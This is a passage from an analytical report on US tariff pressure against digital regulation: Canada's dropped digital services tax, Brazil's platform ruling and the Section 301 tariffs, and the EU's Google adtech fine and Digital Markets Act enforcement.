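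Companies expected to pay the tax, and Google had been adding a 2.5% fee to advertisements shown in Canada since October 2024 to cover it. The Biden administration had requested formal consultations under the North American trade agreement in August 2024, and in February 2025 President Trump told officials in a memorandum to consider a dispute panel under the same agreement or a separate investigation, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump administration warns France and other nations about tax on Big Tech* recounts.

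On Friday 27 June 2025, three days before the payment date, Trump broke off all trade talks with Canada over the tax and said he would announce a new tariff within a week. On Sunday evening Canada's finance ministry said it would not collect the payment and would ask parliament to repeal the law. Talks resumed, with 21 July as the target for a deal. The White House press secretary said Canada had "caved".

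### What Canada got for it

Canada got the talks back but little other identifiable benefit. On 10 July Trump announced that the tariff on Canadian goods outside the North American trade agreement would rise from 25% to 35%, citing fentanyl and Canada's retaliatory tariffs. The increase took effect on 1 August, less than five weeks after the withdrawal. Most Canadian exports complied with the agreement and stayed exempt, but they had been exempt since March, before the withdrawal. Canada removed most of its retaliatory tariffs in September. In October Trump ended the talks again, this time over a television advertisement in which the province of Ontario used Ronald Reagan's words against tariffs.

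The 35% tariff was imposed under the emergency powers law, so it ended because of the Supreme Court's ruling of February 2026, not because Canada negotiated its removal. The American tariffs on steel, aluminium and cars were imposed under a different law and remained in force after the ruling.

Digital rules were meanwhile back in the negotiations. In August 2026 Canada walked out, citing among other things American demands over "discoverability", the rules that make streaming services promote Canadian content. Karadeglija (2026) reports in *U.S. won’t drop digital issues in trade talks* that Dominic LeBlanc, Canada's minister for trade with the United States, said in late August that Washington had withdrawn its position on discoverability, but that the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said the real issue was the money streaming companies must pay towards Canadian productions, a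 proposal the Canadian government has backed away from.

That retreat is more directly relevant to regulation than the tax is. In 2024, Canada's broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, ordered large foreign streaming services to contribute 5% of their Canadian revenue. Streaming companies deciding whether to prepare for such an order must now consider whether the government will back the regulator. Meredith Lilly, a professor of international affairs at Carleton University, expects a deal in which Canada gives up mandatory payments and keeps its discoverability rules.

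In November both sides sounded more hopeful. *More intense U.S. trade negotiations have started, Carney says* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) quotes Prime Minister Mark Carney describing "more intense" negotiations after a call with Trump. Canada's negotiators argued in a private meeting for an early deal, to avoid the economic pain of waiting out Trump's last two years in office, according to *Canada makes case for U.S. trade deal sooner rather than later* (Kapelos, Ha and Walsh, 2026). Greer said a deal was close, but the talks were still stuck on steel, aluminium and cars on 25 November, according to *U.S. trade deal must ‘accommodate’ Canada, says Trump’s representative* (Caruso-Moro, 2026). The newest American tariffs left Canada out, possibly because it had kept negotiating, but it still had no deal seventeen months after giving up the tax.

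### Brazil's ruling and Trump's letter

Brazil's dispute began with a Supreme Court ruling on when platforms are liable for users' posts. Under a 2014 law, a platform was liable only if it ignored a court order to remove a post. On 26 June 2025, the court decided by eight votes to three that this did not protect the public enough. A platform can now be liable without a court order if it leaves an illegal post up after a complaint, and the court presumes that it is responsible for illegal content in paid advertising. Defamation claims still require a court order. For the most serious content, such as child sexual abuse or incitement to terrorism, platforms have to prevent mass circulation even if nobody complains.

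On 9 July Trump wrote to President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva announcing a 50% tariff on Brazilian goods. The letter began with the trial of the former president, Jair Bolsonaro, whom prosecutors accused of plotting a coup after losing the 2022 election. Trump called the trial a witch hunt that should end immediately. He also complained of secret Brazilian court orders to American social media companies and of an unfair trade relationship. The last complaint was weak. The Government of Brazil's *Comments on the Notice of Determination Concerning Action Pursuant to Section 301* (2026) points out that the United States has sold Brazil more goods than it bought in every year since 2008.

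On 15 July the USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into six subjects. Digital trade and electronic payments together made up one, and the others included ethanol and illegal logging. The tariff took effect on 6 August, with exemptions for nearly 700 products, including aircraft and orange juice. By then the Treasury had imposed its sanctions on Alexandre de Moraes, who was also the judge in charge of Bolsonaro's case.

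Lula answered that Brazil's courts were independent and that foreign companies had to obey Brazilian law. The Supreme Court convicted Bolsonaro on 11 September and sentenced him to 27 years in prison. Six days later Lula signed a law on children's online safety and sent Congress a bill to give the competition authority new powers over large digital platforms. The safety law requires age checks and parental supervision of accounts held by under-16s. Congress had also passed a law allowing retaliatory tariffs, but Brazil did not impose any. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization and offered its exporters cheap credit.

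### Two disputes in one tariff

The trial and the digital rules had different causes, and the American measures mixed them in different proportions.

| American measure | Link to digital policy | Link to the Bolsonaro trial | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% tariff (August 2025) | Trump complained of court orders to platforms | Trump demanded an end to the trial | Eased in November 2025; ended after the Supreme Court ruling of February 2026 |
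| Sanctions on Moraes (July 2025) | He had ordered platforms to block accounts | He was in charge of the case | Lifted in December 2025 |
| Section 301 case (July 2025) | Court orders to platforms; the payment system Pix | Not among the six official subjects | 25% tariff since July 2026; more proposed |

Washington relaxed the measures most closely linked to the trial even though the court had convicted Bolsonaro. On 20 November 2025 Trump exempted Brazilian beef, coffee and other foods. American grocery prices were probably the reason, because he had exempted similar foods from most other countries a week earlier. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on Moraes on 12 December, two days after Brazil's lower house voted to shorten sentences such as Bolsonaro's. American officials had welcomed that vote, so politicians outside Lula's government may have secured this relief.

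The trade case outlasted the quarrel over the trial. On 1 June 2026 the USTR (2026) determined that Brazil's practices in all six areas were unreasonable and burdened American commerce. Its digital findings concerned court orders that required American platforms to remove political content and suspend US residents' profiles, sometimes worldwide, and barred the companies from telling the account holders. The USTR also found that Brazil favoured Pix, an instant payment system that the central bank runs and regulates. Crowell & Moring's *USTR Finds Certain Brazilian Practices in Six Issue Areas Actionable* (2026) adds that banks with more than 500,000 accounts must offer Pix and display it at least as prominently as its competitors.

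The USTR said that it was making no finding at that time on the platform ruling of June 2025 or on Brazil's limits on sending personal data abroad. The ruling is the measure that looks most like European platform regulation, but it is not an official reason for the tariff that followed. It may become one, since the words "at that time" leave the question open.

Brazil's government replied on 1 July that Section 301 gave the USTR no "roving mandate" to judge another country's institutions. It wrote that the orders against X protected a police investigation after users had published officers' personal data and threatened their families, and that the orders against the video platform Rumble came from an inquiry into organised crime. It also noted that Google had been the largest company starting payments through Pix for its customers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Pix is a closed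 national champion. Its answer on secrecy was weaker. It said that confidentiality protects investigations and that the parties keep their rights, but those rights do little for an account holder who never learns of the order.

On 15 July Greer imposed a 25% tariff on certain Brazilian goods. The first reason he gave in the USTR (2026) announcement was Brazil's punishment of American companies "for refusing to censor political speech". The tariff began a week later, on top of the temporary 10% import tax, according to *USTR Announces Final Section 301 Tariff Action on Brazil* (2026). The list of exemptions was again long and included farm products, aircraft, medicines and energy.

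In its comments, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) had favored negotiated reforms over broad tariffs. Brazil's government was more flexible than it sounded. Its economic ministries were studying trade concessions in June, according to press reports relayed in *Mídia* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil. Any such offer evidently fell short of what Washington wanted.

On 25 November 2026 the USTR proposed further measures, including a 10% tariff on Brazilian aircraft and higher charges on sugar. Greer said Brazil had made no significant progress. Brazil's government replied that Washington had never sent the negotiating terms it promised in August, and that Brazil "will not yield to this type of threat". Radar Digital's *US proposes new tariffs and Brazil denounces pressure over Pix* gives 14 January 2027 as the hearing date.

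### What each reply cost and bought

Canada gave up an expected C$7.2 billion over five years, and probably some of its credibility with foreign technology companies. In return, talks resumed, but Trump ended them again four months later. Brazil kept its platform ruling, its court orders and Pix, and added a law on children's safety. As a result, it faced US tariffs on a shifting list of goods for most of the sixteen months after Trump's letter. Brazilian exports to the United States fell by roughly 7% in 2025, to about $38 billion, but exports to other countries grew enough to lift the total to a record.

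Brazil had less to lose from this than Canada. The two economies were about the same size in 2024, but the United States imported some $410 billion of goods from Canada that year and about $42 billion from Brazil. The loss from retaliation, L in the model, could therefore be around ten times larger for Canada at the same tariff. Canada would have taken a much bigger risk by copying Brazil, and given what its government knew that weekend, dropping a C$7.2 billion tax was not obviously a mistake. If the government did make a mistake, it was to expect that dropping the tax would reduce the chance of a tariff. The risk that remains after a concession, r0 in the model, turned out to be very high.

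The second difference matters more for regulators. A tax is a government's own policy, which it can suspend over a weekend. No company has broken a rule, and no victim or competitor is waiting for a decision. Lula could not have ended a criminal trial or reversed a Supreme Court ruling that way. Some of Brazil's apparent resolve was therefore an inability to concede, and a truly independent competition or data protection authority is closer to Brazil's position than to Canada's.

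Companies have also seen Brazil's courts enforce their orders. The courts barred X from August to October 2024, until it paid its fines, blocked the accounts at issue and appointed a legal representative. Rumble has been offline there since February 2025. The tariffs therefore give a platform little reason to lower its estimate of p in Brazil. Companies in Canada, by contrast, learned that a law can be withdrawn the day before the first payment is due.

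### Does giving way invite further demands?

Critics of concessions say that giving way invites further demands, and Canada looks like their best example. After Canada dropped its digital services tax, the United States raised tariffs on it and then made demands over streaming. Steve Verheul, formerly Canada's chief trade negotiator, told a conference in October 2026 that "the real battleground" would be control over data, government cloud services, the streaming law and the law that makes platforms pay for news.

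But most of these complaints predate the withdrawal, and the Biden administration had also objected to the streaming and news laws. Brazil's experience also counts against the idea that conceding invites more demands, since Brazil refused and still got a 25% tariff, then a proposal to tax its aircraft. India also fits neither side's argument well. It abolished the last of its digital taxes in April 2025 and faced a 50% American tariff by the end of August, half of it over purchases of Russian oil. Washington seems to have pressed all three countries on whatever it wanted next, regardless of how they had answered the previous demand.

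The evidence better supports a narrower claim that a concession brings little if the other side hasn't promised anything specific in return. Canada withdrew its tax for a chance to negotiate, with no written commitment on tariffs. Britain kept its tax and still signed a trade deal with Washington in May 2025. Several EU members tax digital revenue, yet the EU also reached a deal, finalised in 2026, that caps most tariffs at 15%. Canada might have done better to offer repeal as part of a final agreement, but it had three days to decide and little time to arrange one.

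The withdrawal also did not permanently settle Canada's reputation. If LeBlanc's account is right, the United States dropped a demand within weeks of Canada walking out of negotiations in August 2026. This is weak evidence because it comes from one side, but it is consistent with the idea that the next visible decision can repair part of the damage.

### The threat against European taxes

The US has since broadened the threat. On 26 June 2026 Trump wrote that any country imposing a digital services tax would "immediately" face a 100% tariff on all its goods, whatever trade deal it had signed. He singled out European states that were discussing new taxes. Olof Gill, a European Commission spokesperson, replied that such taxes apply to large companies from any country and that the EU would respond "swiftly and decisively".

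It is doubtful that Trump could impose the tariff "immediately." Swanson and Smialek (2026) explain in *Trump Threatens to Impose 100% Tariff on European Countries Over Tech Taxes* that the president has lacked a quick legal route to such a tariff since the Supreme Court's ruling, though the old Section 301 findings on Austria, France, Italy and Spain could shorten the wait. They add that Trump had threatened French wine with the same rate earlier that month and had not acted on it. New Section 301 actions are the slower route, and Greer said in April that his office had potential actions on digital barriers in draft, according to Hubacker (2026) in *Digital services taxes target of draft Section 301 actions, USTR says*.

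Taxes on artificial intelligence could meet the same response. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, urge AI governance researchers to study a surcharge on tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies bill their customers. At a 10% rate, a company would owe ten cents on every $1 it charged. The country where people use the model would collect the money, wherever the developer had its servers, which makes the surcharge attractive to countries with no large AI companies of their own. Washington objected to the older digital taxes because they also taxed companies where their users were, and *Position* lists a veto by AI superpowers among the objections its proposal has to meet.

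European leaders do not seem to have drawn Canada's conclusion. In late November 2026 they were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax, according to a Politico report cited in Raw Story's *'Tide is turning': EU leaders call Trump's bluff* (2026), and President Emmanuel Macron noted that France had backed such a tax since 2018. But France had dropped an increase in its own tax under American pressure a year earlier, so companies will probably wait for a vote before they believe Europe will adopt one.

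## Google's advertising business: a competition fine delayed, then imposed

In September 2025 the European Commission had less freedom to back down than Canada had over its tax. It had investigated Google's advertising technology for four years and was ready to announce that the company had breached competition law, and the publishers who had complained were waiting for the decision. According to press reports, the Commission delayed the decision because of a tariff on cars. It published the decision four days later.

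### How Google favoured its own exchange

When someone opens a newspaper's website, software auctions the advertising spaces on the page while it loads. The newspaper manages its spaces with a publisher ad server, advertisers bid through buying tools, and an ad exchange runs the auction. Google owns all three kinds of tool: the ad server DoubleClick for Publishers (DFP), the buying tools Google Ads and DV360, and the exchange AdX. DFP had 91% of its market, according to PPC Land's *European Commission releases public Google adtech decision as structural remedies loom* (2026).

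The Commission found that Google had used its tools for publishers and advertisers to steer business to AdX since at least 2014. DFP disclosed the best competing bid to AdX in advance. If that bid was €2.00, AdX could win the space for €2.01, even if its advertiser would have bid €2.50 without that information. Google Ads placed most of its bids on AdX and avoided other exchanges. *Commission fines Google €2.95 billion* (2025), the Commission's announcement of the decision, calls the conduct intentional and links it to the high fee that AdX could charge.

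In its formal charges of June 2023, *Antitrust* (2023), the European Commission had already taken the preliminary view that only a mandatory sale of part of Google's business would fix this. It expected rules on Google's conduct to fail, because a company that dominates both sides of the market and runs the largest exchange can find new ways to favour itself. Bruegel's *European Commission antitrust case targets Google’s dominance of online ad-space buying* (2023) pointed out that no earlier EU case against Google had gone as far as a forced sale. Google replied in *The European Commission announcement about our advertising technology* (2023) that many firms serve both advertisers and publishers, that both groups benefit, and that a forced sale would be disproportionate.

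EU law makes such an order difficult. The Commission can impose a structural remedy, such as a sale, only if no behavioural remedy would be equally effective, or if an equally effective one would burden the company more. It had imposed one only twice before in an antitrust case, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff.

### Four days in September 2025

The EU and the United States had reached a trade deal on 27 July. In the last week of August, the Commission proposed scrapping EU tariffs on American industrial goods and expected Washington to cut its tariff on European cars from 27.5% to 15% in return. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, planned to announce the Google decision on Monday 1 September, and the Commission told Google on the Friday before, according to *Google’s adtech fine pulled at last minute over EU-US trade tensions* (Crofts, Vasant and Hirst, 2025), a report for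 the regulatory news service MLex. Maroš Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, objected, and the Commission suspended the decision hours before the planned announcement.

Reuters' *Google adtech fine on hold as EU awaits lower US car duties* (2025) gave the same reason for the delay a day later, citing three people with knowledge of the matter. Its account of Šefčovič was milder because, in the version Insurance Journal (2025) carried, he had asked questions about Ribera's decision. One source in that version expected the delay to last no more than a month.

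MLex also reported that Gail Slater, then head of antitrust at the US Justice Department, had emailed over the weekend to suggest that Brussels wait. Her department was itself suing Google over the same business, so the email may not have been an attempt to protect an American firm, though it looks like one. American sources told MLex that she wanted to align the timing of the two cases and keep antitrust out of the trade talks. Ribera's staff declined to postpone.

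Very little of this is official. The Commission's spokesperson refused to discuss an ongoing investigation. *Šefčovič says 'procedures exist for a reason' after blocking EU's Google fine* (Crofts, 2025) reports that Šefčovič said on 3 September that he supported Ribera's work on a complex case and that using internal procedures was "nothing out of the ordinary". That comes close to admitting that he had stopped the decision, but not that he did it for the carmakers. The planned date, the objection, Slater's email and the link to the car tariff all rest on unnamed sources. Two news organisations independently reported the same outline, but only MLex reported the email.

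The argument for delaying the fine was serious. European carmakers stood to pay an extra $500 million for August alone if Washington withdrew its offer, according to *EU’s retreat over Google fine sets dangerous precedent for antitrust enforcers* (Crofts, Hirst and colleagues, 2025), and a case that had taken four years could presumably wait another month. But members of the European Parliament said Europe shouldn't give in to tariff threats, and Germany's Monopolies Commission, an advisory body on competition, warned that antitrust could become a pawn in Trump's geopolitics.

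The Commission adopted the decision on Friday 5 September. The car tariff was still 27.5%, so the reported reason for waiting remained, but the delay was now public. A quiet pause of a few weeks would have passed as ordinary slowness and done little harm to firms' belief in the regulator. Once the press had reported the reason, another week without a decision would have confirmed it. The Commission may have acted to avoid this, a guess that fits the dates. The United States still cut the car tariff later that month and backdated the cut to 1 August, so the fine evidently added less to the risk of retaliation than the trade officials had feared.

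Pressure during the delay does not seem to have reduced the fine. Reports before the delay had described the coming penalty as "modest" (Cross-Kovoor, 2025, *EU Stalls on Google Ad Tech Case Amid US Trade Pressure*). The eventual fine of €2.95 billion was the EU's second-highest on Google for abusing a dominant position, and included a 60% increase because the company had offended before. It still came to just over 0.9% of Google's worldwide turnover, against a legal maximum of 10% (Crofts and Hirst, 2025, *Google fined EUR2.95 billion as EU adtech probe overcomes hiccup*).

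Nobody outside the Commission can tell whether officials chose a lower figure from the start with Washington in mind. According to MLex's commentary, Ribera's predecessor, Margrethe Vestager, had already done this in November 2024, when she kept a fine on Meta down to €798 million to avoid angering the newly elected Trump. Such a reduction is much harder to detect than a cancelled announcement because it doesn't change the schedule.

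### The president's reply

Trump responded the same day. He threatened a Section 301 case "to nullify the unfair penalties", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump threatens Europe over ‘unfair penalties’ charged to US companies*, and said Apple should get its money back from an earlier EU case too. He also told reporters that digital taxes and fines had come up the previous evening at a White House dinner with technology executives, including Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company. According to Stolton, Sink and Sisco, in *Trump threatens trade actions after EU fines Google over ads*, he said the executives had complained about the European Union and "weren't complaining about, in that regard, to China".

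This is weak evidence that a company asked for help, though it is the strongest in the case. Trump did not say which executive had complained or whether anyone had requested a tariff. The Section 301 case he had announced did not follow, but he announced one again in July 2026, after the Commission fined Google under the Digital Markets Act.

### A fine now, a sale perhaps later

The Commission used public confrontation for its finding and penalty, which it published and defended, and strategic ambiguity for the remedy. It ordered Google to stop favouring AdX and end its conflicts of interest, and gave it 60 days to say how. It repeated its preliminary view that only a sale would be enough, but set no deadline for its own response. That view had hardly changed since 2023, although the law firm McDermott saw an important shift. The difference was that Google now had to propose a remedy first.

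The Commission might well have proceeded this way even if it had no fear of Washington, because there are ordinary legal reasons for doing so. In a case called Automec, the EU courts established that a company with several lawful ways to end a breach may choose among them. Chilling Competition's *Google adtech towards an ad hoc procedure* (2025), a commentary on a competition law blog, describes the result as a separate procedure for remedies. The company makes a proposal, and the Commission assesses it and, if necessary, spells out the company's duties, which can include a sale.

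Keeping a forced sale in reserve also gives the regulator bargaining power. The fine is fixed unless the courts change it, so only the threat of a worse penalty gives Google a reason to improve its offer. Suppose Google expects a forced sale to cost it €15 billion and thinks there is a 30% chance of one. Its expected loss is €4.5 billion, which is more than the fine, and it should accept any set of conduct rules that costs less than that and removes the threat. If the chance falls to 10%, the expected loss falls to €1.5 billion, and many of those rules no longer seem worth accepting.

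The threat won few concessions at first. PPC Land reports that Google rejected any sale in its November 2025 plan. The company offered instead to send AdX's bids to rival ad servers in real time and to drop its Unified Pricing Rules, which stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. It also promised not to bring back the features that had given AdX its early view of auctions, and suggested a trustee to monitor compliance for three years. Google had proposed much the same terms in the American case, and offering a sale in Brussels would have undermined its argument to a judge in Virginia that one was extreme and unnecessary.

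The Commission then sent questions about the plan to hundreds of companies and organisations. Damien Geradin, a lawyer who had represented the complaining publishers, called the plan "entirely useless". In January 2026 the Commission published a redacted version of its decision, which said the way Google had combined its businesses posed a "special risk" of further offences (Crofts, 2026, *Google’s adtech structure holds ‘special risk’ of reoffending, EU antitrust decision says*). In March it extended Google's deadline for putting measures in place, saying it needed time to analyse the plan.

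A year after the fine, the European Commission had no timetable for finishing the case, according to Euractiv's *Un an après, l'UE bute à nouveau sur le démantèlement des activités* (2026). Campaign groups told Euractiv that Google had earned about €288 million a day in the EU since the decision. At that rate, the fine equals roughly ten days of Google's EU revenue.

### The American case against the same business

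The US Justice Department sued Google over its advertising technology in January 2023, under President Biden, and the Trump administration continued the case. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for publisher ad servers and ad exchanges and had unlawfully tied DFP to AdX. On 5 September, the day of the EU fine and of Trump's threat, the department asked the court to order the immediate sale of AdX. It also proposed waiting two to four years before deciding whether Google had to sell the rest of DFP. In a later brief it argued that "only structural changes" would end the monopolies, almost exactly what the European Commission had written in 2023.

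Brinkema refused to order a break-up on 2 September 2026, calling it "neither realistic nor needed" in a 106-page opinion that the court unsealed two weeks later. Kirkwood (2026), in *Can the EU Still Break Up Google?*, sets out what she ordered instead. Google must make AdX and DFP work with Prebid, the main software publishers use to offer an ad space to several exchanges at once. It must also give up the Unified Pricing Rules and AdX's early view of auctions, let publishers take their data to a rival ad server, and stop favouring its own tools when Google Ads bids for space on other companies' websites. The remedy applies worldwide and lasts six years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Judge Rejects Google AdX Sale, Orders Access for Rivals* (2026).

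In *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Montoya (2026) argues that the ruling changes very little for Google's monopolies, especially since another judge had already declined to break up its search business. Law360 reported in *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* that the Justice Department praised the order but left itself room to appeal the refusal to order a sale.

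### Did agreement between the authorities help?

On paper, the American case should have answered Washington's complaint that Europe singles out American companies. The US government's own lawyers had proved much of the same conduct in court and were asking for a harsher remedy than Brussels had imposed. The Commission plainly saw the value of this, as its press release described the conduct in the two cases as "largely similar" and mentioned the coming American trial on remedies. According to Oxford Analytica's *Instead of breaking it up, the European Commission has fined Google* (2025), Brussels and Washington had allegedly coordinated their actions.

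Trump threatened the EU within hours of the fine, despite the parallel American prosecution. He used about as strong language in July 2026, when the fine was under a European law with no American counterpart. Two cases prove little, but there is no sign in them that the parallel prosecution softened the White House's response.

Part of the explanation is probably that the two authorities agreed about the breach, while the president objected to the fine. The Hill reported that he accused the EU of "effectively taking money that would otherwise go to American Investments and Jobs". The Justice Department's case could force Google to change its business but would not send €2.95 billion to Europe. The White House and the Justice Department also wanted different things, and the department had no control over tariffs. The department's agreement about the breach gave Brussels a good answer to the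 charge of discrimination, but it could not stop the president from making the threat. That answer still matters to judges and to European governments deciding whether to back the Commission.

Agreement with the US government also had a drawback, which became clear only when the American judge refused to order the sale. Until then, the Commission could have ordered Google to sell AdX and pointed out that the US government wanted the same thing. Such an order would now go further against an American company than an American court was willing to go. Johnny Ryan of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties told Euractiv that Brussels had hoped the American courts would impose the break-up so that it wouldn't have to.

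The ruling also creates a legal difficulty for the Commission. EU law rules out a forced sale if a behavioural remedy would be equally effective, and Google can argue that the American order is such a remedy. The Commission can reasonably reply that its finding covers a market that Brinkema's does not. It found Google dominant in advertisers' buying tools as well as ad servers, whereas Brinkema rejected the government's claim about the advertisers' side. Google's dominance on both sides creates the conflict of interest.

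Google's November plan has also become less attractive to the Commission because the American order already requires most of what the company offered, including in Europe. If the Commission accepts the plan, it will have gained very little beyond the fine.

The Commission's silence on the remedy was easy to excuse until September 2026, since any sensible regulator might have waited for the American judgment. An appeal by the Justice Department could excuse further delay. Without an appeal, companies have more reason to blame the delay on tariffs, as Ava Lee of the campaign group People vs Big Tech already does. The Commission's spokesperson told Euractiv that it would study the American ruling and that its own procedure remained independent.

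## Apple, Meta and Google under the Digital Markets Act

The advertising case took four years partly because competition law made the Commission prove that Google dominated its markets and had abused that position. The DMA requires neither, and the Commission should aim to decide within twelve months of opening a case. It is therefore harder to blame a slow decision on the difficulty of the work, and firms can more reasonably take it as a sign that the Commission is reluctant to enforce the law.

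The gatekeepers' duties took effect on 7 March 2024. On 25 March the Commission opened five investigations into Apple, Meta and Google. It fined Apple and Meta after thirteen months and Google after twenty-eight.

### What the companies did

Apple takes a commission of up to 30% when someone buys a digital item inside an iPhone app. Many developers sell the same item for less on their own websites. The DMA entitles them, free of charge, to tell customers about the lower price and send them there. Apple allowed a link to a website but did not let developers show the lower price in the app, and it charged a fee on anything the customer bought in the following week. The Commission found that restrictions of this kind kept customers from learning about cheaper offers.

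In November 2023, Meta gave European users of Facebook and Instagram a choice: let it combine their personal data from different services to target advertisements, or pay a monthly subscription for an ad-free version. The DMA requires Meta to offer people who refuse to have their data combined an equivalent service that uses less of their data. The Commission decided that a paid subscription did not meet that requirement.

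Google's breach in its search engine is harder to identify, because almost anything on a results page is arguably part of the search. PPC Land's *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services* describes the 153-page decision. The Commission asked whether Google was offering a separate service on the results page, whether other firms offered similar services that also ranked there, and whether Google gave its own more prominence. It found that nine services met all three conditions. Six help people buy, book or find things, such as hotels and flights, and the others provide translations, sports information and games. For example, someone who searched for solitaire got a box with a playable game that Google had written.

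Google replied that the law defines search results as information in any format, including direct answers, so these boxes were search results. The Commission accepted the point about format but judged each box by its function. It reasoned that a box does the job of a comparison site if it lets people filter hotels by date and compare prices from offers Google has assembled. This reasoning is more persuasive for hotel boxes than for a box containing a solitaire game.

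The other Google case resembles Apple's. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google kept developers in its Play store from freely promoting offers available elsewhere, including in other app stores. Google may charge a fee for finding a developer a new customer, but the Commission found that Google charged too much for too long.

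### Four fines of almost the same size

| Fine | Amount | Share of worldwide turnover | Legal maximum (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, April 2025 | €500m | 0.14% | about €36bn |
| Meta, April 2025 | €200m | 0.13% | about €15bn |
| Google Search, July 2026 | €460m | 0.13% | about €36bn |
| Google Play, July 2026 | €430m | 0.12% | about €36bn |

The shares use 2024 revenue for Apple and Meta and 2025 revenue for Google. The shares are close enough that a gatekeeper could now make a fair guess at its own fine.

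The Commission's one official reason for leniency in the search case was that the decision was among the first under the DMA. Novelty could also explain the leniency of the April 2025 fines, but so could fear of Washington, and outsiders have no good way to tell the two apart. The Commission cannot cite novelty indefinitely, so the next fine will be more informative than these four.

The search fine works out at roughly €16 million for each month of a breach that lasted about 28 months. If the campaign groups' estimate of Google's EU revenue (€288 million a day) is right, the breach earned Google more than the fine as long as favouring its own services raised that revenue by more than about 0.2%. That seems a small increase, given that Google fought the case for more than two years.

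Daily penalties are a much stronger threat. If a company ignores a decision, the Commission can charge it up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for every day of delay. For Google that is about €49 million a day, so ten days at the maximum would cost more than the search fine. But the Commission has to adopt a further decision before the penalties start, which gives the company's home government another chance to object.

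The April 2025 fines came four weeks after the twelve-month target and two weeks after President Trump had suspended most of his new tariffs on the EU for 90 days. The White House called the fines "a novel form of economic extortion". A month later Trump threatened the EU with a 50% tariff, citing "ridiculous Corporate Penalties" among other grievances, then postponed it within two days. It is hard to say how much the fines contributed to the threat, since he also cited value-added tax and the trade deficit.

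### Talks after the fines

The Commission gave Apple and Meta 60 days to comply. Apple announced new terms on the last day, 26 June 2025. Developers could promote their offers and link to any outside destination, but Apple replaced its old fee with several smaller ones that could still add up to about 20% of a sale. It also appealed against the decision. In July, the press reported that the Commission was preparing to accept the new terms.

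In November 2024, before the fine, Meta cut the subscription price and added a free version with less personalised advertisements, so the fine covers only March to November 2024. The Commission was not satisfied with the free version and warned in the summer of 2025 that it might impose daily penalties. In December 2025 Meta committed to giving users a clearer choice, from January 2026, between sharing all their data for fully personalised advertisements and sharing less for less personalised ones.

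The Commission almost certainly imposed no daily penalties on either company during this time. ITIF's *The EU’s Latest Google Fine Confirms the DMA Was Built to Target* (2026), published a few days after the Google decision, puts total DMA fines to date at nearly $2 billion, of which the fines on Apple, Meta and Google account for about $1.8 billion.

The threat probably still had some effect, since Apple is unlikely to have picked the last day of its deadline by chance. Meta's case is less encouraging, because it didn't make an acceptable offer until more than five months after its deadline and paid nothing for the delay. Other gatekeepers may have concluded that a company won't have to pay as long as it keeps negotiating. The Commission may have held back because it thought the talks were going well, or because it was negotiating a trade deal at the same time.

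### Did enforcement slow down under Trump?

In *Making Enforcement Negotiable?*, a June 2026 study for the Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome, Küsters tried to answer this by counting official documents on digital competition law. The documents were collected by SCiDA, a project at the universities of Düsseldorf and Newcastle. The main comparison covers 103 documents from March 2024 to May 2026. Of these, 36 date from the ten and a half months before Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and 67 from the sixteen and a half months after it.

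| Documents per month | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 3.44 | 4.05 | +18% |
| Formal enforcement decisions | 1.34 | 0.85 | −37% |
| Press releases | 1.15 | 1.63 | +42% |
| Compliance reports | 0.67 | 0.73 | +9% |
| Other | 0.29 | 0.85 | +193% |

The Commission published more but made fewer decisions. The number of records of workshops where competitors and campaign groups can question gatekeepers' compliance also fell, from 12 to 4. Küsters concludes that enforcement has become "more communicative and less binding".

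The study also found that earlier documents more often contain words such as "subsidiaries" and "headquartered", which the Commission uses when deciding which companies are gatekeepers. Later documents more often contain words such as "dialogue", "concerns" and "effectiveness". This shift could reflect political caution, or simply that the Commission had finished designating companies and begun to supervise them.

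Küsters considers the patterns consistent with political interference but cautions that the database is selective and the period short. The law's natural progress from designation to supervision or a shortage of staff in the Commission's competition department might also explain the patterns.

The numbers are weaker evidence than these caveats suggest. Multiplying the monthly rates by the length of each period gives 14 formal decisions before the inauguration and 14 after it, so the 37% decline arises only because the second period is six months longer. If the underlying rate had not changed, chance would still produce a drop this large about one time in six. The count also gives every decision the same weight, although two of the later decisions imposed fines and none of the first 14 did.

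The 12 earlier workshops seem to come from SCiDA's whole record, which begins in December 2020, rather than only the shorter period, because the table's four categories already account for all 36 documents in that period. If so, the Commission held about one workshop every four months both before and after the inauguration. It held several of the early workshops in 2022 and 2023, while it was preparing to apply the law.

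Küsters found ten European Parliament questions about the DMA submitted after the inauguration. In the first four, from March to September 2025, members treated the law as a burden on European business, and one complained that it was delaying a translation feature for wireless headphones. From November 2025, members asked whether particular companies were obeying it. Ten questions are very few, but they suggest that by 2026 the European Parliament was pressing the Commission to enforce the law.

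The Commission judged its own work more favourably. Its first statutory review, published on 28 April 2026, found the DMA "fit for purpose" and in no need of new legislation. The review credited the law with shifting browser market shares, because phones must now let people choose a browser, and with beginning to open up messaging between rival apps. It also conceded that gatekeepers had found ways to delay or limit their compliance. The review and Küsters can both be right, because the review covers changes in the market and Küsters how often the Commission takes binding decisions. The frequency of those decisions will matter more to a firm deciding whether to risk a breach.

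The study's most serious example was a substantial fine over Google's search results. Citing a newspaper commentary, Küsters wrote that the Commission had prepared the fine but had not issued it, because commissioners had intervened under American pressure. The Commission issued the fine two months after the study's data ended. If SCiDA counts July's two fines and two further sets of orders to Google as formal decisions, these alone raise the later rate from 0.85 to about 1.0 a month.

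### July 2026

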